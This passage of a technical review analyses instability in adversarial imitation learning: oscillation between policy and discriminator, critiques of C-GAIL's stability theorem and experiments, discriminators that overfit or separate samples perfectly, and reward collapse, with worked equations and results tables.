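$$z = \frac{-(4+k) \pm \sqrt{(4+k)^2 - 16\kappa}}{2}.$$

When $16\kappa$ exceeds $(4+k)^2$, the square root is imaginary and the policy and discriminator spiral around the match. The policy therefore overshoots only if it learns fast enough. Without the pull ($k = 0$), the boundary is $\kappa = 1$, which is the value for the GAIL reward when the policy climbs its expected reward at the same rate as the discriminator climbs its own objective. With the AIRL reward and the same rates, $\kappa = 2$ and the pair spirals.

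The spiral always winds inwards, though, because the real part of $z$ is negative for every positive $\kappa$. With infinitely small steps, the model has no lasting oscillation.

Real training takes steps of finite size. With steps of size $h$, and both networks updating at once, the equations become

$$w_{n+1} = w_n - h\big(4q_n + (4+k)w_n\big), \qquad q_{n+1} = q_n + h\kappa w_n.$$

Each step now multiplies the size of a spiralling deviation by $\sqrt{1 - h(4+k) + 4\kappa h^2}$. This factor is below 1, and the swings die out, only if

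$$h\kappa < 1 + \frac{k}{4}.$$

The discriminator's own step must also satisfy $h(4+k) < 2 + 2\kappa h^2$, which matters mainly when the policy is slow. If the step exceeds this limit, the discriminator overshoots its target.

The table starts the policy at 60% A with $D = \tfrac12$ for both actions, and uses $\kappa = 4$.

| Pull $k$ | Step $h$ | $h\kappa$ | Limit on $h\kappa$ | A after 2 steps | After 4 | After 6 | After 8 |
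|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 54% | 42% | 49% | 56% |
| 0 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1 | 46% | 43% | 70% | 24% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2 | 54% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 2 | 46% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Without the pull, the swings shrink by about 8% per step at $h = 0.2$ and grow by about 11% per step at $h = 0.3$. With $k = 4$, the deviation soon disappears at either step size.

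The pull raises the stability limit by a factor of $1 + k/4$, but it weakens the reward by the same factor. With a fixed policy, the discriminator settles at $w = -q/(1+k/4)$, so at $k = 4$ a given mismatch produces only half the gap between the actions' rewards that it would without the pull.

Halving the policy's speed would raise the limit on $h$ by the same amount, but the pull also makes the discriminator settle faster. At $h = 0.2$, a policy at half speed loses about 28% of its deviation per step on average, whereas a policy with the pull loses more than 60% per step once the correction is under way.

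The model also suggests a way to tell oscillation from noise. The policy reverses direction when $w$ crosses zero, so it is furthest from the expert when the two actions' rewards are about equal, and the reward gap is large when the policy passes the expert's level. Unrelated noise in the two networks would not produce this pattern. Recording the learned reward for the same few state-action pairs throughout training could reveal it, but a return curve alone could not.

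### What the model leaves out

The order of the updates matters a great deal. In the equations above, the policy always learns from a reward that is one step old. In Ho and Ermon's loop, the discriminator updates first and the policy learns from the result. The condition for stability then becomes

$$h(4+k) + 2\kappa h^2 < 2,$$

and a larger $k$ makes it harder to satisfy. With $\kappa = 4$ and no pull, training is now stable at both step sizes. With $k = 4$ it is stable at $h = 0.2$, barely, and unstable at $h = 0.3$. For small steps the pull still damps the swings faster, but it no longer allows larger ones. Methods with a critic probably resemble the simultaneous version more closely, since a critic's estimates lag behind the reward.

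In this model, the policy's step is also proportional to the reward gap. Trust region policy optimisation instead limits how far the policy moves, and some implementations rescale rewards, so a weaker reward does not necessarily slow the policy. With more than one state, changing an action changes which states come next. A neural discriminator cannot adjust its score for one state-action pair without affecting others, and sampling noise keeps disturbing both networks. The equations are a good approximation only near the match, and by the eighth step of the unstable case the policy is too far from it, choosing A 24% of the time. The model therefore illustrates a mechanism but is not suitable for choosing a learning rate.

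It does show why damping matters. If the $-(4+k)w$ term were missing, $z$ would be purely imaginary. The pair would then circle the match forever in continuous time, and spiral outwards for any finite step. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, refer to an example of this kind from the theory of generative adversarial networks. (Certain gradient penalties are another way to add damping.)

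Dann and colleagues train a simulator against an adversary and prove that the average of each side's strategies over time converges. Like the guarantee from Zahavy and colleagues, this proof covers only the average. The average can converge even if the strategies keep cycling, just as the average position of a point moving around a circle converges to the centre. The proof therefore does not rule out cycling, although Dann and colleagues conclude that it does.

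### C-GAIL's theorem

Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024), in *C-GAIL*, made the most direct attempt to explain oscillation in GAIL and remove it. Like the two-action model, their analysis treats training as a dynamical system with infinitely small steps, but it covers any number of states and actions. Their formulas define $D$ as the policy's probability. With $D$ as the expert's, they read

$$\frac{dD(s,a)}{dt} = \frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{D(s,a)} - \frac{\rho_\pi(s,a)}{1-D(s,a)}, \qquad \frac{d\pi(a|s)}{dt} = \rho_\pi(s)\,A^\pi(s,a).$$

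Here $\rho_\pi(s)$ is how often the policy visits state $s$, and the advantage $A^\pi(s,a)$ is how much better action $a$ is than the policy's average action in that state, counting future rewards. The reward at each step is $-\log(1-D) - \lambda\log\pi(a|s)$, the usual GAIL reward plus the entropy bonus.

Training can only converge to a point where neither $D$ nor $\pi$ changes. Luo and colleagues found that the ideal outcome, with $\pi = \pi_E$ and $D = \tfrac12$ everywhere, is generally not such a point when the policy's objective includes an entropy bonus. The discriminator's rate of change is zero there, but the policy's generally is not, so even a policy that already matches the expert would drift away.

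When $D = \tfrac12$ everywhere, every action earns the same reward of $\log 2$, so actions differ only in the bonus. The policy can then gain by acting more randomly than the expert, or by heading for states where it can. The exception is when the expert always picks uniformly among the same number of actions, because the policy cannot be any more random. Luo and colleagues also prove that the ideal outcome becomes a rest point when $\lambda = 0$.

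This observation is correct and useful, but it does not explain oscillation. Take the 70/30 expert from the worked case, with the GAIL reward and a fairly large bonus, $\lambda = 0.1$. With an ideal discriminator, the policy settles at choosing A about 67% of the time, where A's small reward advantage exactly balances the bonus for choosing B more often. This is the wrong point, but the policy has converged to it, and the theorem does not imply that it would oscillate around it. If anything, the bonus damps oscillation, because it pushes the policy back towards an even split.

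The abstract of *C-GAIL* states that GAIL "cannot converge to the desired equilibrium" but doesn't mention the bonus. The theorem does not apply to most of Ho and Ermon's experiments, which had no bonus. Luo and colleagues want to keep the bonus because it encourages exploration and guards against overfitting. Someone who agrees could instead treat the shifted equilibrium as the goal. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) takes roughly this approach. It proves how fast adversarial imitation learns from finite data when the objective regularises both the reward and the policy.

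### The controller and its proof

In control theory, a standard way to move a rest point is to add a correcting term, or controller, to each equation. For the discriminator, Luo and colleagues chose $-k(D - \tfrac12)$, the same pull as in the two-action model. For the policy, they added a constant that cancels its drift at the ideal outcome and a term $\alpha(\pi/\pi_E - 1)$ with adjustable strength $\alpha$.

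They could prove stability only in a simplified setting where trajectories last one step. Each state-action pair then evolves independently, which leaves two numbers to follow, $D$ and $\pi$ for that pair. Let $c$ be the probability of the state and $E$ the expert's probability of the action. Near the ideal outcome, small deviations in $D$ and $\pi$ change according to the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} -8cE-k & -2c \\ 2c & (\alpha - c\lambda)/E \end{pmatrix}.$$

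Deviations die out if the sum of the diagonal entries (the trace) is negative and the determinant is positive. The determinant is

$$\frac{(8cE+k)(c\lambda-\alpha)}{E} + 4c^2,$$

so both conditions hold whenever $\alpha < c\lambda$. The published proof has $-4c^2$ in place of $+4c^2$. This slip makes the stated conditions stricter than they need to be, and the stability result survives it. The result is local: it guarantees convergence only if both networks start close enough to the match.

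Setting both $\alpha$ and $k$ to zero also satisfies the corrected conditions, so stability in this setting doesn't require the pull on the discriminator. The constant in the policy's equation moves the equilibrium, and the system's own damping stabilizes it.

The one-step policy equation also does not require the action probabilities to sum to one. With no bonus and $D = \tfrac12$, it raises the probability of every action in the state at the same rate, $c\log 2$. Probabilities that sum to one cannot all rise, and this growth also conflicts with the general result that the drift vanishes at $\lambda = 0$. Part of the controller's constant therefore corrects an artefact of the simplification.

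The practical algorithm drops the policy's controller altogether, because computing it requires the expert's action probabilities, which are what the method is trying to learn. What remains is an extra term in the discriminator's objective,

$$-\frac{k}{2}\Big(D(s,a) - \tfrac12\Big)^2,$$

applied to both expert and policy samples. Luo and colleagues say plainly that this version has no convergence guarantee, even in the one-step setting. They also acknowledge that their analysis ignores the finite steps of real training.

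C-GAIL dropped the part that moved the rest point. The remaining part makes the displacement slightly worse, because it weakens the discriminator's reward and leaves the entropy bonus at full strength. In the 70/30 case with $\lambda = 0.1$, a pull of $k = 4$ shifts the resting policy from about 67% A to about 65%. If C-GAIL improves training, the theorem about the rest point does not explain why, and extra damping is a more likely reason.

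### The experimental results

C-GAIL seems to improve training. Luo and colleagues first added the term to a standard implementation of GAIL and changed nothing else. The table gives the mean return and standard deviation on five simulated control tasks.

| Task | Expert | GAIL | C-GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2408 ± 110 | 2087 ± 187 | 2411 ± 21 |
| Half-Cheetah | 3465 ± 162 | 3293 ± 239 | 3435 ± 50 |
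| Hopper | 2631 ± 19 | 2579 ± 85 | 2636 ± 8 |
| Swimmer | 298 ± 1 | 295 ± 3 | 298 ± 0 |
| Walker2d | 2631 ± 112 | 2589 ± 121 | 2633 ± 12 |

The gain in return is large only on Ant, since GAIL was already close to the expert elsewhere. The standard deviation drops much more consistently. Luo and colleagues interpret this drop as lower variance between runs, so it is evidence of reproducibility rather than of smaller swings within a run. The two may be related, because an oscillating run can stop at a high or a low point, but the table can't show whether they are.

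A second set of experiments provides evidence about the swings themselves. It added the term to DAC, the replay-buffer method of Kostrikov and colleagues, and used four expert demonstrations and five random seeds. Luo and colleagues report from the return curves that the range of oscillation fell more than threefold on Walker2d and about tenfold on Ant. On Reacher, DAC's return kept spiking after it reached the expert's level, but this did not happen with the added term.

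These effects are large, but no formula is given for the range of oscillation. The curves are also averaged over the five seeds, which hides swings that happen at different times in different runs. Chan and colleagues' within-run measures would have suited the question well, but none are reported.

Learning was often faster too. On Hopper, the number of gradient steps needed to reach 95% of the maximum return fell from 0.51 million to 0.06 million, though on Walker2d it fell only from 0.43 million to 0.41 million. At the end of training, the Wasserstein distance between the policy's states and the expert's (roughly the least total movement that would turn one set of states into the other) was less than half of DAC's on all five tasks. Weakening the reward would probably not have this effect by itself, so the result suggests that less oscillation lets the policy get closer to the expert.

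Luo and colleagues tried strengths of $k$ = 0.1, 1 and 10 with ordinary GAIL and report faster, steadier learning at all three. They conclude that users would not need to tune $k$ carefully. The improvement at $k = 0.1$ is puzzling, because in the two-action model that value raises the stability limit by only 2.5%. The extra term is also at most 0.0125 per sample at that strength, compared with a classification loss of about 0.69 per sample for a discriminator that guesses at random. Neural networks may amplify this small effect in a way the model does not capture, or some of the improvement may be noise between runs. Repeating the comparison with many more seeds would help to settle this.

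Results on other tasks were mixed. On five Atari games, with ten runs each, C-GAIL had a higher mean score than GAIL on four and a lower one on Seaquest (1,389 against 1,474). On Pong, the means were 0.34 for C-GAIL and −1.73 for GAIL, a small difference given standard deviations of 9 and 18. Luo and colleagues also added the term to DiffAIL, an adversarial method whose discriminator uses a diffusion model. The spread between runs fell on all four tasks, but the mean return fell from 5,143 to 4,207 on Ant and from 5,362 to 4,837 on Half-Cheetah. These lower returns were closer to the expert's 4,228 and 4,463, which counts as better imitation but worse performance on the task itself.

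### Later work on the same instability

Independent replications of C-GAIL's effect on oscillation seem to be missing. Chirra and colleagues cite it as one of several improvements to discriminator training, but their experiments do not include it. They suspect that much of the instability comes from the formula that turns the discriminator's output into a reward. Using a language model to propose and combine formulas, they searched through 200 candidates and arrived at

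$$r = \tfrac12\,\sigma(\ell)\,\big(1 + \tanh \ell\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the logit and $\sigma(\ell) = 1/(1+e^{-\ell})$. This reward always lies between 0 and 1.

Near the match, the formula's reward rises with a slope of 0.375 in the logit, compared with 0.5 for the GAIL reward and 1 for AIRL. In the two-action model, switching from GAIL to this formula would cut $\kappa$ by a quarter and make overshooting a little less likely. Chirra and colleagues give a different explanation, based on the reward for actions far from the expert's. They averaged over 16 seeds, many more than Luo and colleagues. But we cannot tell from their experiments which explanation is right, because they measured final performance and the policy's entropy, not swings within a run.

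A more drastic remedy is to give up the adversarial game. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) does this with an inverse reinforcement learning method that treats the reward and policy as parts of one model and raises the likelihood of the expert's demonstrations. The method guarantees that no reward update lowers this likelihood, which would prevent it from oscillating. However, the guarantee assumes that the algorithm can compute the best policy for each reward exactly, and practical learners only approximate it.

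## Discriminators that overfit or separate the data perfectly

The policy and discriminator can oscillate only while the discriminator's scores respond to the policy's behavior. Sometimes the scores barely respond because the discriminator labels nearly every sample correctly, whatever the policy does. Papers tend to call this overfitting. Blondé and colleagues trace GAIL's overfitting to a discriminator that trivially distinguishes expert samples from policy samples, and they list varied remedies, including label smoothing and data augmentation. But a discriminator can separate the samples this well for several reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

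### Memorising, irrelevant cues and real gaps

A discriminator may overfit in the strict sense by memorising its demonstrations. With only 100 recordings, it can learn details that identify those particular recordings and then reject new ones from the same expert.

The discriminator may also rely on a difference that is real but unrelated to the task. If the lighting was dimmer in the expert's recordings than in the learner's, the discriminator can separate the two by brightness, in new demonstrations as well as those it trained on. It can also use a human operator's idle pauses, which may be one reason why human demonstrations need more regularisation. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark based on a tabletop ball game, warns that its discriminator may separate the samples by action magnitude alone.

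The behaviours themselves may also hardly overlap. A simulated humanoid that keeps falling over moves nothing like an expert walking, and any reasonable classifier can tell the two apart. The discriminator is correct in this case, but labelling everything the policy does as "not the expert" provides no information about which failures came closest to the expert's behaviour.

Training accuracy is high in all of these cases, so other checks are needed to distinguish them. One is to run the discriminator on demonstrations held out of training. Another is to run it only on frames from those demonstrations that show no task behaviour, such as the first moments of an episode.

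| How the discriminator separates the samples | Recognises held-out demonstrations? | Separates task-free frames? |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised details | No | No |
| Irrelevant but real difference | Yes | Yes |
| Real gap in behaviour | Yes | No |

In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated robot arm to lift a block, using a discriminator that judged camera images. Two extra blocks lay on the table as distractors. The discriminator memorised the blocks' starting positions in all 100 human demonstrations. Its scores approached 1 for those demonstrations but fell below 0.5 for 25 held-out ones. The researchers then started the policy's training episodes from block positions taken from the demonstrations, so that the discriminator could not use the positions to tell the two apart, and the policy did much better. This second test is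 stronger because it removes the suspected cue and measures the effect on learning.

In another experiment, the expert's robot had a gripper of a different colour, which also hurt the baseline. Held-out demonstrations would not have exposed this cue, since they show the same gripper. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) defines spurious features as those that do not generalise beyond the training set, which covers the memorised block positions but not the gripper's colour.

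A discriminator with low accuracy can also provide a poor reward. In *KlaskTron-IL*, GAIL's discriminator had an accuracy of 55–60% and a loss of about 0.68, close to the 0.69 of random guessing, but the policy still played badly. When the researchers probed the discriminator, its logit fell steadily with distance from the ball. It had learned that experts stay close to the ball, which is true and relevant but only a small part of playing well.

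### The perfect-discriminator argument

*Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) gives the standard theoretical account of perfect separation. The paper is about image generators, and its central concept is a distribution's support, roughly the set of samples the distribution can produce.

Suppose the real and generated images have disjoint, closed and bounded supports, separated by a minimum distance $\delta > 0$. Let $D$ equal 1 within $\delta/3$ of the real support and 0 within $\delta/3$ of the generated support, with a smooth transition between the two regions. This discriminator has accuracy 1, but it is constant near every real or generated sample, so its gradient with respect to its input is zero on both supports.

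A perfect discriminator can also exist when the supports intersect, provided that both have fewer dimensions than the space they sit in. Two curves on a sheet of paper usually cross at isolated points, and a random sample from either curve has zero probability of landing exactly on a crossing. The curves could align perfectly along a whole stretch, but an arbitrarily small random shift would break the alignment. Arjovsky and Bottou prove that, in general, if the supports do not align perfectly in this sense and each distribution is spread continuously over its own support, there is a discriminator with accuracy 1 and zero gradient, except on a set of samples with probability zero.

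The premise of low dimension is plausible for images. A generator turns a short vector of random numbers into thousands of pixel values, so its outputs can occupy only a low-dimensional subset of the space of images. Natural images seem to occupy a low-dimensional subset too.

Two things follow. The Jensen–Shannon divergence equals its maximum of $\log 2$ and both KL divergences are infinite, even if the two slices lie extremely close together, so a generator can improve a great deal without reducing any of them. There is also a limit on the gradient that reaches the generator through the discriminator. If $D$ is within $\epsilon$ of the perfect one, in both value and slope, the size of that gradient is below

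$$M\,\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon},$$

where $M$ bounds how strongly the generator's output depends on its parameters. A better discriminator therefore means a smaller gradient.

Arjovsky and Bottou trained a generator for 1, 10 or 25 epochs, froze it, and then trained a new discriminator from scratch. The discriminator's accuracy reached 1, sometimes in fewer than 50 iterations, and the generator's gradient shrank by up to five orders of magnitude within 4,000 iterations. This happened even when the generator had trained for 25 epochs and its images looked good. They proposed adding noise to the discriminator's inputs, which spreads out the distributions of real and generated data until they overlap.

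*Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (2017) points out that training on finite samples also inevitably produces a discriminator that is constant on each set of samples. A flexible enough function can always separate two finite sets of points that have no point in common, even if both sets came from the same distribution. Perfect training accuracy therefore can't establish that the distributions have disjoint supports.

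### How much of it applies to imitation

The vanishing-gradient argument mostly doesn't apply, because the policy learns only from the reward's values. Diwan and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, but argue that sensible policy updates still need a smooth reward. Blondé and colleagues tried adding the reward's gradient with respect to the action to the policy's normal update, but only when the two pointed in similar directions. This brought no improvement, because the two were almost always slightly opposed. A policy that learns only from the reward's values therefore probably loses little when the discriminator's gradient vanishes.

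A perfect discriminator gives $D = 0$ to every state-action pair the policy visits, so the GAIL reward is $-\log(1-0) = 0$ for all of them. In episodes of fixed length, a constant reward makes no action better than any other.

A trained network only approaches this limit, however. If it assigns $D = 0.01$ and $D = 0.001$ to two policy samples, it classifies both correctly and confidently. Their GAIL rewards are 0.010 and 0.001, and their AIRL rewards are −4.6 and −6.9. The AIRL reward is still clearly higher for the first sample, and the GAIL reward would be too if the learning algorithm rescaled it. A discriminator with an accuracy of 1 can therefore still rank samples usefully. The quality of the ranking depends on how the network behaves between the expert and policy samples, which the theorem does not determine.

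The premise about supports also needs checking. In the worked case, the expert and the policy both sometimes choose each action, so no perfect discriminator exists. A policy that adds Gaussian noise to its actions has some chance of taking any action in any state it reaches, so its support can be disjoint from the expert's only if the two visit different states. Discriminators that judge transitions from one state to the next are more vulnerable to perfect separation, because physics allows only a thin set of next states from any given state, and movements recorded from a human body may fall slightly outside what a simulated body can do.

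### Retraining a discriminator on a walking humanoid

Diwan and colleagues applied Arjovsky and Bottou's experiment to adversarial motion priors, a method that uses this kind of discriminator. They trained a humanoid to walk from 74 motion clips, froze the policy after 0.5, 2 or 5 million samples, and retrained the discriminator against it. The discriminator's accuracy reached 1.0 within 75 iterations. Its input gradient and its scores for the policy's movements both fell rapidly to zero.

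This shows that perfect separation is easy to reach in imitation as well, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. They report no accuracy on held-out clips, so memorisation remains possible, though it seems unlikely to be the full explanation. At the batch size of 512 they list for this method, 75 iterations cover about 38,000 expert samples, which leaves little opportunity to memorise them individually. Frames from the same clip are very similar, however, so the discriminator could still have learned to recognise the clips. A real difference between the policies' behaviour and the expert's is more likely, because even the longest-trained of these policies had completed only a twelfth of a full run. Retraining the discriminator against a fully trained policy would be a much harder test of the theory.

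Policies trained in full adversarial runs still learn to walk, run and kick, which Diwan and colleagues call an open question. They suggest that the discriminator's inputs keep changing. In normal training, the discriminator never trains for 75 iterations against a single frozen policy, so it may never come close to perfect.

Another possible answer comes from a different experiment, in which they added growing amounts of noise to expert data and recorded the discriminator's scores. The scores were very erratic, but on average they declined with distance from the expert's data. A policy that learns from thousands of simulated humanoids at once may average out much of the variation in the scores and follow the overall trend. Episodes in these runs also begin in states taken from the expert's motions, so the policy's data overlaps somewhat with the expert's even when the policy is poor.

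Żołna and colleagues tested perfect separation in a method that puts demonstrations in the replay buffer. They replaced the discriminator with an oracle that gave every expert frame a reward of 1 and every learner frame a reward of 0. On plain block lifting, the policy still achieved about half the return of their own method, probably because the critic trains on the rewarded demonstrations and learns to assign high values to similar states. With distractor blocks on the table, the policy learned nothing. Some of the success credited to discriminators in such methods may therefore come from the demonstrations in the buffer.

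### The information bottleneck

The best-known remedies date from 2018 and 2019, and they restrict what the discriminator can use. Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, limited the amount of information that reaches the classifier. An encoder network turns each state $s$ into a Gaussian distribution over codes, $E(z|s)$, and the classifier sees only a random code $z$ from that distribution. Training imposes the limit

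$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(E(z|s)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I))\big] \le I_c,$$

averaged over equal numbers of expert and policy states. If every state produced the same standard Gaussian, the left side would be zero and the code would carry no information. The encoder has to spend its small budget on whatever best separates the two sides. A penalty weight enforces the limit, rising when the average exceeds $I_c$ and falling when it is below.

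Separating two equally common classes perfectly requires one bit of information, or about 0.69 nats. Peng and colleagues set the limit $I_c$ to 0.5 nats. If this limit held exactly, the classifier's accuracy on the noisy codes could not exceed about 95%. The policy's reward is less restricted because they compute it from the mean of the code's distribution, without the noise.

They trained a simulated humanoid on single motion-capture clips, each with about 100 samples. The table gives the error in joint rotation, in radians, averaged over three seeds.

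| Skill | GAIL | GAIL, noisy inputs | GAIL, gradient penalty | Bottleneck | Bottleneck and gradient penalty | Hand-designed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Cartwheel | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Dance | 1.31 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Run | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Spin kick | 1.07 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

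The bottleneck at least halved GAIL's error on every skill except running, where GAIL already performed well. Adding noise to the discriminator's inputs, as Arjovsky and Bottou proposed, was much less reliable. Peng and colleagues suggest that a network can learn an internal representation in which fixed noise has little effect, whereas the bottleneck adjusts the noise to keep the expert's and the policy's data overlapping. They also used video frames to train a policy to run, a task on which both GAIL and a reward based on pixel differences failed.

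Peng and colleagues attribute these gains to greater overlap between the distributions. But the entire training set is one short clip, so reduced memorising would explain the gains equally well, and the experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations. The bottleneck should not help much against irrelevant cues. If lighting separates the samples perfectly, it takes the least information to encode, so a tight limit on information favours it. Żołna and colleagues similarly argue that strengthening general-purpose regularisation can make matters worse when an irrelevant feature is easier to use than a relevant one.

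### Forbidding irrelevant cues

Their own method, TRAIL, gives the discriminator examples of what to ignore. The designer assembles two constraining sets, one of expert observations and one of the learner's, that differ only in irrelevant ways. By default these are the first 10 frames of each episode, before anyone has done anything useful. Let $G$ be the usual GAIL objective for the discriminator. TRAIL maximises

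$$G(\text{expert}, \text{policy}) - \mathbf{1}\big[\text{accuracy} \ge \tfrac12\big]\, G(\text{constraining sets}),$$

where the accuracy is the discriminator's accuracy on the constraining sets. Whenever it does at least as well as chance on them, the second term trains it to do worse, so it has to unlearn the cue.

TRAIL also restarts an episode when the discriminator's score stays above the episode's median for 10 steps in a row, a sign that the learner is probably succeeding. Without these restarts, successful behaviour would appear in both the expert's and the learner's data, and the discriminator would be pushed towards irrelevant cues to tell them apart.

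TRAIL reached the level of the human demonstrators on four manipulation tasks, while ordinary GAIL failed. GAIL with the restarts did worse than TRAIL on all four and failed completely at inserting a block, so the constraint itself matters. But the constraint was not sufficient for lifting with distractors, where TRAIL's return was about 180 out of 200 with random changes to the images during training and about 10 without them. Without those changes, the discriminator could presumably still memorise details from later in the episodes, which the constraining sets don't cover.

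The method also requires knowing which frames are free of task behaviour. Increasing the number of frames from 10 to 20 did no harm, but performance gradually declined beyond that. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* later tried to avoid the need to identify such frames by using a penalty from invariant risk minimisation, which favours features whose relation to the label stays the same across different settings.

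### Treating the policy's samples as unlabelled

Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, objected to GAIL labelling everything from the policy as a negative example. As the policy improves, more of its behaviour is as good as the expert's, and the discriminator can tell the two apart only by irrelevant details. They proposed treating expert data as successes and the policy's data as an unlabelled mixture in which a share $\eta$ are successes.

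Write $R^1$ for the average loss when a set of samples has the label "success", and $R^0$ for the loss when it has the label "failure". The failures can't be picked out, but their loss can be estimated by subtraction:

$$(1-\eta)R^0(\text{failures}) = R^0(\text{policy}) - \eta R^0(\text{expert}).$$

The discriminator then minimises

$$\eta R^1(\text{expert}) + \max\big(-\beta,\; R^0(\text{policy}) - \eta R^0(\text{expert})\big),$$

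with a small $\beta \ge 0$. The maximum is there because a real loss can't be negative, whereas a flexible network can drive the estimate far below zero.

As long as $\eta\rho_E \le \rho_\pi$, the ideal discriminator under this loss is $D = \eta\rho_E/\rho_\pi$. With $\eta = 0.5$, the 50/50 policy in the worked case gets $D = 0.7$ for A and 0.3 for B, the same ranking as before. Under perfect separation, however, once $D$ is close to 1 on the expert's samples, $R^0(\text{expert})$ becomes huge, the estimate drops below $-\beta$, and the maximum replaces it with a constant. Lowering the policy's scores any further then no longer reduces the loss. Some of the policy's samples can keep high scores, but which ones do depends on the network's own tendencies, as Xu and Denil acknowledge.

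The held-out test gives good evidence that GAIL's discriminator memorised its training demonstrations. While a policy learned to lift an object, the discriminator kept recognising those demonstrations but recognised fewer and fewer held-out ones. The discriminator trained with the new loss kept recognising 100% of both sets, and both discriminators rejected a held-out set of failures. The policy trained with the new loss nearly matched the expert at lifting. On a harder stacking task, it clearly beat GAIL but did not match the expert.

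The weak point is $\eta$, which Xu and Denil choose by search and keep fixed, although the true share of successes starts near zero and rises during training. The discriminator classifies everything as a failure if $\eta$ is too low and as a success if it is too high. Yoon and Seo face a related problem in offline training, where supplementary demonstrations of unknown quality may include good behaviour. They found the discriminator unstable early in training and added a term that pulls its output towards a target ratio, so that it doesn't depend on binary labels alone.

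### Diffusion-based discriminators

Much of the recent work changes the discriminator's architecture instead. A diffusion model learns to predict the noise added to a sample, and its error is usually lowest on samples like those in its training data. If the model is trained on expert data, its error can therefore measure how expert-like a sample is. *Diffusion Imitation from Observation* (2024) warns that a policy can exploit a frozen model by finding states that have a low error but look nothing like the expert's. It keeps training the model on data from both the expert and the policy, and gives the network a label for which of the two to assume.

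*Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) uses a discriminator of this type for robot movement:

$$D = \sigma\big(L_\pi - L_E\big),$$

where $L_E$ is the prediction error under the label "expert" and $L_\pi$ the error under the label "policy". It adapts an earlier method, DRAIL, and credits that method with less overfitting to the demonstrations than an ordinary discriminator. *SD2AIL* (2025) instead averages $e^{-L}$ over the diffusion steps to get $D$, and adds synthetic demonstrations to the expert's. More demonstrations should make memorising harder, provided that the synthetic ones are accurate. If they aren't, the policy will imitate their errors.

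A diffusion model trained as a binary classifier has the same ideal output as any other discriminator. If the expert and policy distributions have disjoint supports, a perfect one would also score every policy sample zero, and a gripper of the wrong colour would still be enough to identify the learner. Any advantage must come from how the network generalises from limited data. Testing it on held-out demonstrations and task-free frames would measure this directly and be more informative than another comparison of final returns.

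## Rewards that stop guiding the policy

In reward collapse, the learned reward no longer ranks the policy's options usefully, typically because it is nearly constant. This may happen when a discriminator separates its training samples perfectly and gives all of the policy's samples nearly the same score. Perfect imitation also produces a flat reward, so a flat reward is not always a failure.

### Flat rewards, good and bad

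The reward can become flat in three situations.

| Situation | $D$ on expert samples | $D$ on policy samples | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The discriminator wins | Near 1 | Near 0 | Usually poor |
| The policy matches the expert | ½ | ½ | Good |
| The discriminator is too weak | Near ½ | Near ½ | Poor |

When the discriminator separates expert samples from policy samples almost perfectly, its loss falls towards zero, so the problem is visible in the training logs. However, a policy that matches the expert looks the same in the logs as a discriminator too weak to detect the difference. One way to tell these cases apart is to freeze the policy and train a larger discriminator from scratch on expert and policy samples. If the new discriminator can tell held-out expert samples from held-out policy samples, the old one was missing a real difference.

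A constant reward gives the policy no direction when all episodes have the same length, because every episode then has the same return $G$. Policy gradient methods follow

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[G \sum_t \nabla \log \pi(a_t|s_t)\Big].$$

Since $G$ is constant, it comes out of the expectation. Every remaining term averages to zero, because in any state

$$\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\nabla\log\pi(a|s) = \sum_a \nabla\pi(a|s) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

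Even when the learned reward is constant, a single batch can give a nonzero policy gradient. If the constant is positive, the actions that happened to be sampled most often become more likely. Most algorithms subtract a critic's prediction from the return, which removes this effect once the critic has learned the constant. If the objective includes an entropy bonus, only the bonus then changes the policy consistently, by making it more random.

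Learned rewards are never exactly constant, so their usefulness depends on how large their differences are relative to the noise. Many implementations of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy gradient algorithm, rescale the learning signal to have the same spread in every batch. A reward that varies very little can then still guide the policy if its ranking is reliable, but if the small variations are mostly noise, the rescaling amplifies that noise.

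### A calm loss curve with poor play

In the GAIL run in *KlaskTron-IL*, for example, $D$ stayed near ½ while the policy was poor. In the game, two players steer magnetic pegs from beneath a board and try to knock a ball into each other's goal. Training ran for about 5 million simulated steps and was numerically stable, with a loss just below that of random guessing. The policy drifted to the centre of its side and stayed passive. Playing against itself, it scored 0.116 goals per episode, compared with 0.102 for behavioural cloning, but about 20% of its episodes ended with a peg in a goal, compared with 16% for cloning.

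The discriminator ranked distances to the ball perfectly, but its logit fell only from 0.09 to 0.00 as the distance grew. These logits correspond to values of $D$ between 0.52 and 0.50, and to GAIL rewards that differ by only about 0.05, a signal that PPO failed to use.

The discriminator's loss gives only a lower bound on the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the policy and the expert. For an ideal discriminator, the average loss is $\log 2$ minus this divergence, and any other discriminator has a higher loss. A loss of 0.68 on fresh samples therefore shows that the divergence is at least 0.01, but it could be as high as its maximum of 0.69.

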